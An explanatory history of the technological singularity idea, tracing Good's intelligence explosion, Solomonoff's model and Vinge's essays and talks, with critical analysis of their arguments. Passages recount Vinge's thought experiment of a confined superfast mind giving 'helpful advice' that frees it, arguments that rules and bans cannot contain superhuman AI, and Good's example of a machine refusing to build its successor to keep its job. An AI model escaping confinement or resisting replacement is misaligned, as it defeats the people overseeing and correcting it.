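# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity, from speculation to engineering programme

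## Runaway machine intelligence before Vinge, 1958 to 1982

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of intelligence greater than any human's, after which people's models of the future would stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the phrase this meaning in 1983. Other writers have used it for a chain of machines that design ever better machines, or for a general acceleration of technology. Both ideas are older than Vinge's. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the first in the 1960s, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a version of the second in 1958.

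For decades, it was mostly essayists and novelists who wrote about runaway machine intelligence. The subject now concerns engineers as well, because AI companies want their systems to take over AI research. These systems are language models and AI agents. Language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. AI agents are language models connected to software tools so they can carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing, running and correcting a program.

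The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it has no value, and its values grow without limit as x approaches zero. A function can also have a singularity where its values stay finite. The absolute value of x has one at zero, where its value is 0, because the graph turns a sharp corner there and has no single slope. In physics, a singularity is a place, such as the centre of a black hole in general relativity, where the equations of a theory stop giving usable answers, usually because density or curvature grows without limit.

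Writers on technology have borrowed the word "singularity" in two senses. Some mean that a measured quantity, such as computing speed, would go to infinity by a certain date. Others mean only that a rule that described the past would no longer hold.

### Ulam's report of a conversation

John von Neumann, who worked on set theory, quantum theory, game theory and the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend Ulam wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life as people knew it could not go on.

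In the memoir, Ulam did not date the conversation, make clear which of the two men chose the word, or include any reasoning behind it. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, he described his first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of his friend von Neumann, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words.

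Ulam and von Neumann were mathematicians, and may have meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. In complex analysis it is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however close one looks, instead of approaching a single value or infinity. That would suit a future nobody can predict. A page later Ulam joked that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Singularities obstruct that technique. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and one sentence is not enough to tell which sense was intended.

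Ulam wrote on the same page that his friend von Neumann had been right in most of his guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War and about the war's military course. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Ulam thought he had taken too exclusively rational a view of history, possibly because he applied game theory too formally.

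In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted the sentence as a forerunner of his own idea, but von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The sentence supports his reading, since it mentions technology and ways of life but not thinking machines.

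The forum post *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reprints an account of von Neumann's ideas about machines that build machines, written by Warren McCulloch, an early theorist of neural networks. Experience with simple machines suggests that whatever a machine makes will be simpler than the machine itself. Von Neumann proposed that this limit disappears above a certain level of complexity. A general-purpose computer with an assembling device and a copier for its own program could gather parts and build a machine like itself. That removes one obstacle to a runaway, because the offspring need not be worse than the parent, but a runaway also requires offspring that are better.

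### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, argued that they would be. He made the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long chapter in a yearbook on computing. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
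2. The design of machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

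Later writers call the process in steps 3 and 4 recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of improvement. They usually call the machine in step 1 a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task.

The third step is sound for the first round. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a better designer than any person should be able to improve on their work. This step only needs the machine to surpass people at designing machines, which is much less than Good's definition requires. The trouble comes at the fourth step, where Good wrote "unquestionably" but gave no argument. If the second machine adds half of the first machine's ability, the third adds a quarter, the fourth an eighth, and so on, then every machine is better than its maker, but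 none is ever twice as good as the first. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large as the easy ones run out, a condition that researchers now try to measure as the returns to research effort.

I. J. Good argued that a machine able to take the first step toward an intelligence explosion was within reach. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He concluded from Bowden's remark that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

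Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), gives more detail on how the process might start. He proposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He used "explosive" to mean far faster progress than any science had ever known, with medicine, for instance, making giant strides every month. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

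This essay is also more cautious than the famous paragraph. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, people would have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as searching stored information and translating. He suggested in a note that a ceiling could arise because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can grow too large. An editor objected separately that some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. This matters for step 4 because designing better minds could be such a problem.

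Both texts deal with a machine that declines to cooperate. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself piece by piece, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. This would keep the explosion going, but it would not help satisfy the proviso about docility in step 5. If anything, it would make docility harder to ensure, since the people in charge would be overseeing the same machine as it changed. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

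Good thought an ultraintelligent machine could be dangerous, although his 1965 chapter opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages later he estimated its value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. Good suggested a million times that for the machine, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. According to his assistant, Good wrote in an unpublished 1998 note that he suspected the machine would lead to human extinction.

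Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He presented this as an opinion and did not derive it from a trend or model. The century ended without such a machine. His description of the design has held up better than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would work massively in parallel, be fluent in ordinary language and be educated partly by positive and negative reinforcement.

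That design was the main subject of the chapter, which runs from page 31 to page 88. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of those pages, while about twenty cover a theory of the brain that Good adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stay active together for a fraction of a second. Good added smaller "subassemblies" that remain active for perhaps ten seconds after the assembly has tired. On this theory, two thoughts are associated to the extent that they share subassemblies.

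Another eleven pages compare human memory with retrieving library documents by index terms. Other sections cover communication and meaning, and a mathematical appendix covers how to measure the information that several events carry about one another. Good calculated that if a person could word every proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links for each pair of associated propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle meaning for reasons of economy. He made no comparable calculation for the intelligence explosion.

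### Exponential growth and growth to infinity

"Explosion" can mean two kinds of growth. One is exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant. A computer whose speed doubles every two years is 32 times as fast after ten years and about 1,000 times as fast after twenty. Its speed is finite at every date, so the curve has no singularity, although people who look only at the latest part of it often feel that it has just turned upwards.

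In the other kind the doubling time itself shrinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the risks of AI, gave the standard illustration in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists, in November 1996. Yudkowsky started from the regular doubling of computer power every two years, usually known as Moore's law. Suppose that computers reach human equivalence and do the research that produces the next computers. The doubling still takes two years of the researchers' own working time, but once they run twice as fast, two years of their work fit into one year of the calendar. The next doubling takes six months, the next three. The intervals add up to

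2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

The sum has infinitely many terms but totals 4, because each term covers half the remaining distance to 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years elapsed | Speed | Speed with steady two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
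| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 3.875 | 32 | 3.8 |
| 10th | about 34 hours | 3.996 | 1,024 | 4.0 |

The points in the fourth column all lie on the smooth curve speed = 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. This is 1/x again, with its singularity moved to t = 4. The corresponding growth rule is dx/dt = x²/4, where x is the speed. Exponential growth would have x on the right-hand side instead of x². Any power of x higher than the first produces an infinity at a finite date.

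The four-year figure assumes, for simplicity, that each new speed arrives all at once at the end of a doubling. If the researchers speed up continuously instead, the other assumptions give an infinite speed after about 2.9 years. Either way, the transition would be what later writers call a soft takeoff, which takes years to decades, rather than a hard takeoff, which takes hours to months. But in the stepwise version, every doubling after the third falls within the last six months, so people living through it might find it abrupt.

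Nobody in the exchange proved that machines would follow this curve. Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Hanson (1996) replied to the series by objecting first that computer power is not the same thing as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) later called the series an introductory illustration of positive feedback and said it did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified continuing the doubling forever or assuming that the machines would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He was no less confident of explosive growth, however, and complained that the series ignored increases in intelligence as distinct from speed.

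Another objection is physical. A contributor to a collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist because equipment and power supplies fail. In the equation above, a small drag proportional to x only delays the infinity, but a drag that grows faster than x² prevents it, and the curve levels off. Real machines must meet the second kind of resistance somewhere, since no computer can be infinitely fast, but the equation does not show whether this would happen at ten times human speed or a billion times.

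### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff introduced a model of this kind to the academic literature in 1985, just after Vinge first wrote about the singularity. He had attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where artificial intelligence got its name. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts that in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction that uses many alternative descriptions of the same data.

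In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) laid out a series of milestones and estimated when each would come. Dartmouth was milestone A. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected between 1986 and 2035. He expected milestone C, a machine that improves itself, and milestone D, a machine that understands English, five to ten years after that, between 1991 and 2045. Later milestones were machines with capacities well beyond those of a single human. He then derived an "infinity point", a finite date at which the modelled growth becomes infinite.

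The result has the same logic as the halving series. The pace of improvement depends at first on how many people do the research and how well they work, but once machines take over the research, it depends on the improvements already made to them. Good had described this feedback loop in words, and Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form that could be used to estimate a date.

The dates were very uncertain. Milestone B alone had a window of fifty years, and that uncertainty carried over to every later date. A transcriber who added up the intervals for an online edition of Solomonoff's essay puts the arrival of general human-level machine intelligence anywhere from 2022 to 2076. The model gives a quite definite length for the last stage, but its start is uncertain by half a century because it depends on a theory of problem solving that nobody had in 1985.

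## What Vinge claimed, 1983 to 2024

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to the subject through fiction more than twenty years before Solomonoff published his model. According to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), he wrote the story "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school. *Analog* printed it in March 1966. In the story, experimenters have given a chimpanzee human intelligence through surgery and a wireless link between his brain and a database. The chimpanzee accidentally gains access to the United States government's main database. Vinge later used the term "intelligence amplification" for the human version of this idea, raising people's intellectual ability through computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate machine mind.

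A human writer can imagine a chimpanzee with human intelligence, but it is much harder to write a person whose intelligence has been raised by the same amount. *True Names...And Other Dangers*, Leggiere's review of Vinge's 1987 collection, quotes him as saying that he had tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Vinge thought writers could at best "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge".

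In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters who have skipped forward in time inside force fields emerge after the rest of humanity has vanished. They may be the only survivors of a singularity or of an alien invasion, and Vinge never has to describe the event itself. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* identifies this book and its predecessor, *The Peace War* (1984), as the origin of his idea of a spike of change so intense that humanity would be unrecognisable afterwards.

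In a 2001 interview, reprinted in part in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him there that things would become very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, because the creative drive would no longer come from people. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

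In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He wrote that this prospect had made it impossible for writers like him to set a realistic story in an interstellar future, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

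### The symposium essay of 1993

Ten years later Vinge developed the column into *The Coming Technological Singularity*, for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
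- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that a person with a computer counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as another reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the routes are not independent, because a halt in hardware progress would set back all four. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and ten years later he added that the biological route does too, indirectly.

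Vinge's thirty-year estimate also came largely from hardware, because computing power had followed a steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To keep his forecast from being pushed back each year, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

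Vinge reported that participants at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, a gap that would close in about twenty years if computing power doubled every two years. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion, which would take 66 years to close at the same rate.

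Vinge's window is nearly the same as the majority's range for hardware alone. Yet he also expected "lots of false starts" with the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His window is consistent with that expectation only if hardware reached parity with the brain in the earlier part of Moravec's range.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to lead to runaway progress, and he explained this by an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by whether the animals that have it live or die. People can simulate a change in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open an equally wide gap between themselves and humans. Once greater intelligence drove progress, that progress could include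 creating still more intelligent entities, each in less time than the last.

Vinge called this an "exponential runaway", though rounds that keep getting shorter would make growth faster than exponential. Like Good, he did not show that the improvements would stay large.

Vinge expected people to notice the singularity approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until only a small elite did anything truly productive, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Ideas would also spread faster. Radical ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture, but now seemed to him to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. The decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it. He imagined one of them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic"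 and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

### Confinement, rules and bans

Good's argument held only if the machine was docile. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about building machines from single molecules, agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming, but argued that people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules, examine their results and use them safely.

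Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against relying on physical barriers to confine a machine. He imagined a person locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could find "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and a week of the masters' time gives the prisoner about 19,000 years. The danger comes from the machine's advice, so masters who ignored all of it would be safer, but they would have little reason to build the machine.

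If the masters let in data slowly, however, the prisoner can learn about them only as fast as it arrives, and more time to think about the same few facts may not reveal a way out. The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to distrust confinement, but it does not establish Vinge's conclusion that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

Vinge called the fast prisoner an example of "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind with a higher clock speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind different in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He granted that something different might happen if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after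 the singularity would have to start from the strong kind.

Vinge suggested that a strongly superhuman entity would communicate at many bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. It could copy and merge pieces of its ego, and its self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Even an immortal person would have to change in this direction, because a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Vinge concluded that the new era would be deeply strange even if it came about benignly, because the usual ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

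Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics forbid robots to harm people, and Vinge called the dream behind them wonderful. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. Buyers may still prefer the restricted machine if the rules reduce its ability only slightly, or if unrestricted machines harm their own users.

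He also expected competition to defeat bans, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He gave no example of an attempted ban and did not discuss agreements under which governments inspect one another. Such agreements would weaken the competitive incentive, since a state that can verify that its rivals are holding back has less to fear from doing the same.

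Vinge wrote that the results could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and he suggested that it might not be the most frightening. A post-human world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, and its rulers might build such minds into devices as components or treat them as people treat animals. But small events can set off very large changes, and because people would start this one, they might be able to choose better initial conditions.

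### His projects for intelligence amplification

One way to choose the initial conditions was to choose the route. Vinge thought intelligence amplification very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation, he guessed, could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He did not want AI research to lose money. He wanted computer scientists to see that research on networks and interfaces was equally profound, and he listed work that they could begin:

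- Combine people and programs on problems usually left to machines, such as hill climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeated small improvements. New displays would let human intuition steer the search.
- Aim for a closer merging of human taste and machine graphics in art.
- Allow teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments.
- Build interfaces that do not tie the user to a seat in front of a computer.
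- Make decision-support programs more symmetrical, so that the user guides the program as much as it informs the user.
- Develop group software that makes a team more effective than its members, with something like rules of order for a "combination organism".
- Exploit the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. Vinge thought this was advancing fastest and might lead to the singularity before anything else on the list.
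- Connect nerves to silicon, first for artificial limbs and then for direct links to the brain.

Vinge wrote that a brain link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. At that rate, surgeons might not need to pick the target neurons precisely. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but researchers would first have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a channel to the existing senses would be harder still, so Vinge proposed experiments on animal embryos, in which the brain would form with the connections already in place.

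To measure progress, the chess proposal included tournaments open to mixed teams of humans and computers. Vinge noted that tournaments open to computers had helped AI research, and hoped that mixed tournaments would do the same for amplification. A later anthology printed the essay with his comments from 2003 (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*). In them he reported that the world champion Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players. He had also reread Good's 1965 chapter and found that Good had already proposed chess teams of humans and computers.

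The essay outlined a research programme with a goal, specific projects and, in chess, a public test. The programme had no staff or budget, and no way to measure whether a team with software was approaching superhuman intelligence in general. Vinge counted on work already under way for other reasons, and he pointed out that most developers of this technology did not recognise it as intelligence amplification.

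Vinge had hoped his list of proposals would yield clearly safer approaches to the singularity, but admitted that it did not. An early reader warned him that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Humans also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind designed from scratch might be gentler than an amplified person. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

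### How the singularity could fail to happen

Vinge also tried to imagine the signs that no singularity was coming. The philosophers' arguments against thinking machines might be right, or the brain might be billions of times more powerful than existing computers. In either case, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for each new generation of chips. Signal processing might become very impressive, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress, as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

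In his comments of 2003, Vinge decided that this passage had missed the strongest argument against a singularity. Computers might acquire enough raw power while people failed to organise it into anything superhuman. He put the worry as a half-joking counterpoint to Moore's law: the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If S stands for software, H for hardware and k for a constant,

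S = k log H.

Under Moore's law, hardware improves about a thousandfold every twenty years. With k = 1 and logarithms to base 10, a rise in H from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises S from 3 to 6, and the next thousandfold gain raises it only to 9. Software then improves by the same amount in every period while hardware grows exponentially, and doubling a program's effectiveness requires squaring the machine's power.

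The law does not by itself prevent a runaway. In the halving series, dx/dt = x²/4, so the growth rate is proportional to the speed x. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the logarithm of x, the equation becomes dx/dt = cx log x, where c is a constant. Speed then stays finite at every date, but for x above 1 it still grows faster than any exponential. The singularity fails only if software becomes too weak to support research on better hardware, so that hardware stops improving too.

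In a September talk to the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) listed this among the symptoms of failure, along with the collapse of large software projects and a demand for hardware that no longer kept up with Moore's law. He had already set a novel in such a future, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in which people thousands of years from now still work with many layers of inherited software. In an interview about the book with the newsletter Prometheus (1999), he said the "one great imponderable" was whether hardware would go on improving and whether people would achieve superhuman intelligence.

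Vinge (2007) gave his fullest account of failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, presented to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes thinking over thousands of years. It describes an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail ever more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers then have less use for better chips, so manufacturers slow their schedules, and Moore's law breaks down even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials science also stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers. Data storage keeps improving longest because its structure is simple and regular. People end up with superb audio-visual entertainment and vast databases that no software can properly use. Vinge imagines old nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking what happened to the singularity.

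The scenario is testable because its events come in a set order. Large software projects fail first, and hardware progress then slows because nobody can exploit it. If hardware slowed because of physical limits on chips while software flourished, that would be little evidence for or against Vinge's Murphy's law.

Another symptom on the 2007 list was that creating software remained a job for software engineering. Vinge had described the alternative in April 2005 at a meeting of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Vinge (2005) predicted that near a singularity, ordinary engineering would still work for clearly specified projects, and mathematical proof for a few very constrained ones. For huge projects whose customers could not say exactly what they wanted, programming would come to resemble evolution, embryology, sociology or teaching. He asked his audience what it would mean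 to trust such software with people's lives.

At the Long Now Foundation he sketched three futures without a singularity. In one, the nuclear standoff returns. In another, a golden age, the population falls peacefully and living standards are high everywhere. The last is a wheel of time, in which disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and people rebuild it. He found the wheel much more plausible than the golden age, and urged research on longer lifespans and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Such settlements would need launch costs at least ten times lower. He still held to his main forecast. In 2005, 2007 and 2010 he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, which leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

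### Hard and soft takeoff

The 1993 essay was vague about how long the transition would take, suggesting it might be days or months. Vinge later distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one, and his figures varied from one occasion to the next.

| Occasion | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Comments of 2003 | a few hundred hours | decades, perhaps more than a century |
| USENIX, April 2005 | a few days or a few hours | years |
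| Accelerating Change, September 2005 | perhaps less than 100 hours | years |

The distinction mattered to Vinge because it determined whether planning could help. A soft takeoff would leave time to experiment and correct mistakes, and he saw many reasons for hope in it. A hard takeoff would come without obvious warning, like an earthquake. It might be a side effect of an innocent experiment, or even an inadvertent marketing success. In 2003, Vinge had thought that an arms race would be the most nightmarish cause. Two states would run rival projects for superhuman power, and the equivalent of decades of human espionage might take place in the last few hours, after people had surrendered all control.

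This gave him a new argument for intelligence amplification. He said in September 2005 that it might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events near the runaway and exert some thoughtful control. He took the objection about evolved aggression seriously and proposed two remedies. Governments should encourage public work on amplification, since they could not stop secret military work, and as many people as possible should benefit from amplification. He argued that humanity as a whole was already a source of greater wisdom than any single human.

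By 2008 he leaned towards the fast version. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) appeared in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he described five scenarios, any of which he thought could happen by 2030. Four of them, AI, intelligence amplification, biomedicine and the internet, correspond to his routes of 1993. The fifth, which he called Digital Gaia, is a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects that becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He told the magazine Lightspeed that he expected the paths to mix, and that he separated them because that made them easier to track.

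In 2008, Vinge thought a hard takeoff would probably result from deliberate research. A group would explore the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment worked, and the world would change within hours. To support this, he compared it to the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and to the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

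Neither comparison supports a timescale of hours. The worm copied itself very quickly, but the copies were no more capable than the original, so its speed isn't evidence of how fast software can improve. Early humans outpaced other animals by a large factor but still took many thousands of years to transform the planet, so the human case supports a large jump in speed but doesn't establish how long the jump takes.

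### The 2010 talk to AI practitioners

In July 2010 Vinge spoke at a conference on innovative applications of artificial intelligence. Friends had been asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and Vinge (2010) answered that he still expected it between 2005 and 2030. Computers had reached petaflops, a million billion calculations per second, in line with Moravec's hardware projections. He thought the starkest progress in AI was that computer models and Bayesian statistics had taken over the sciences.

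He then told his audience that he thought "we (I mean, you!)" would achieve everything the AI optimists had hoped for, and that if they did not, the problems they could not solve would be revelations in themselves. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the various paths to the singularity, many without knowing that they were part of the enterprise.

Vinge's list of paths had changed again. It still included AI, intelligence amplification, networks together with humanity, and Digital Gaia, but biomedicine no longer had its own entry. He expected the machines' share to grow in the long run, because the human side would stay limited to a few billion people however good the networks became, while the machine side had much more room to expand.

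Since so many projects were advancing together, Vinge asked what would happen if most of them succeeded. His favourite analogy for the singularity had long been the rise of humans among the animals, which the animals could not have foreseen, but this question led him to think the Cambrian explosion might be closer. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex life forms appeared over some millions of years, and he suggested that the coming era could bring as much variety in decades.

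Good had wanted a single ultraintelligent machine under the United Nations. The Cambrian comparison implies many kinds of mind, and Vinge wondered whether all of them would get to exist or whether the first arrivals would block the rest. He noted that people and their near-term enhancements were among the early arrivals, so they could keep up with the first events and perhaps influence them. He also gave a reason for later minds to keep ordinary humans around, which was that machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses compared with living things, and humans would be "the all-purpose backup" after a disaster.

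His own list of talks continues with one on group minds at Singularity University in 2012 and ends with one in 2013 called "Species of Mind", the same title as the 2010 talk. Vinge died in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024, aged 79, six years before the end of his window.

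## Whether the world after the singularity can be predicted

Vinge gave dates and warning signs for the singularity, but his main claim about the time after it was that people could not foresee it. Later writers named this claim the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole. The wiki entry *Event Horizon Thesis* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, defines it as the view that superintelligence will have alien and unpredictable results, different in kind from those of other technologies.

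### How the event horizon became attached to Vinge

In *Omni* in 1983, Vinge compared the transition to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, not to the event horizon around it. His 1993 essay does not use the term "event horizon". He wrote there that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He thought that at the singularity itself people would have to discard their existing models, because a different reality would take over.

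By 1998 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of technology, had sorted ideas of the singularity into three kinds. One was the "wall" or "prediction horizon", a date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. When a commentator cited this list, Vinge replied that it captured part of what he had meant. He had taken "singularity" from general relativity to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

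In September of that year, in a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey wrote that the singularity's "event horizon" moves. He argued that people whose intelligence grows as they approach it can also see further, so they never reach it.

In a September 2007 post on the blog of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools: the event horizon, accelerating change and the intelligence explosion. He attributed the event horizon to Vinge and called it the original meaning of "singularity". *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a planned set of answers about "Friendly AI", adopted the same three labels.

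Yudkowsky was right that Vinge had made unpredictability part of the idea, but Vinge treated it as a consequence of superhuman minds. If such minds appeared and people could predict them fairly well, the event horizon thesis would be false, but the main event in Vinge's forecast would still have happened.

### What a horizon hides

The event horizon of a black hole is a surface that nothing, including light or any other signal, can cross from the inside. The blog post *The event horizon is near* suggests that "event horizon" might be a better name for the singularity, and warns that gravity would tear apart anyone who came close to a black hole's horizon. That is true of a black hole with the mass of a few suns. At the horizon of one with the mass of many millions of suns, the difference in gravity between an astronaut's head and feet is so slight that the astronaut could cross without noticing.

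General relativity still works at the horizon. Physicists can use it to calculate what would happen to the astronaut on the way in, even though no report from inside could reach them. The equations stop giving usable answers only at the singularity.

An event horizon prevents observation and return, but not prediction. Astronomers can predict next year's eclipses without observing next year because their model will still apply. Vinge claimed that our models would stop applying, so a singularity is a better image for his claim than a horizon.

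The event horizon is a better image for the claim that people cannot turn back than for the claim that they cannot predict what comes next. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, used the image in 2025 when he wrote that we are "past the event horizon". Neither claim implies the other. Someone in a canoe just above a waterfall may know exactly what is coming and still be unable to paddle back, while the weather a month from now is unpredictable even though nobody has passed a point of no return. Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban on AI supports the claim that people cannot turn back, but showing that the results would be unpredictable requires a separate argument about minds.

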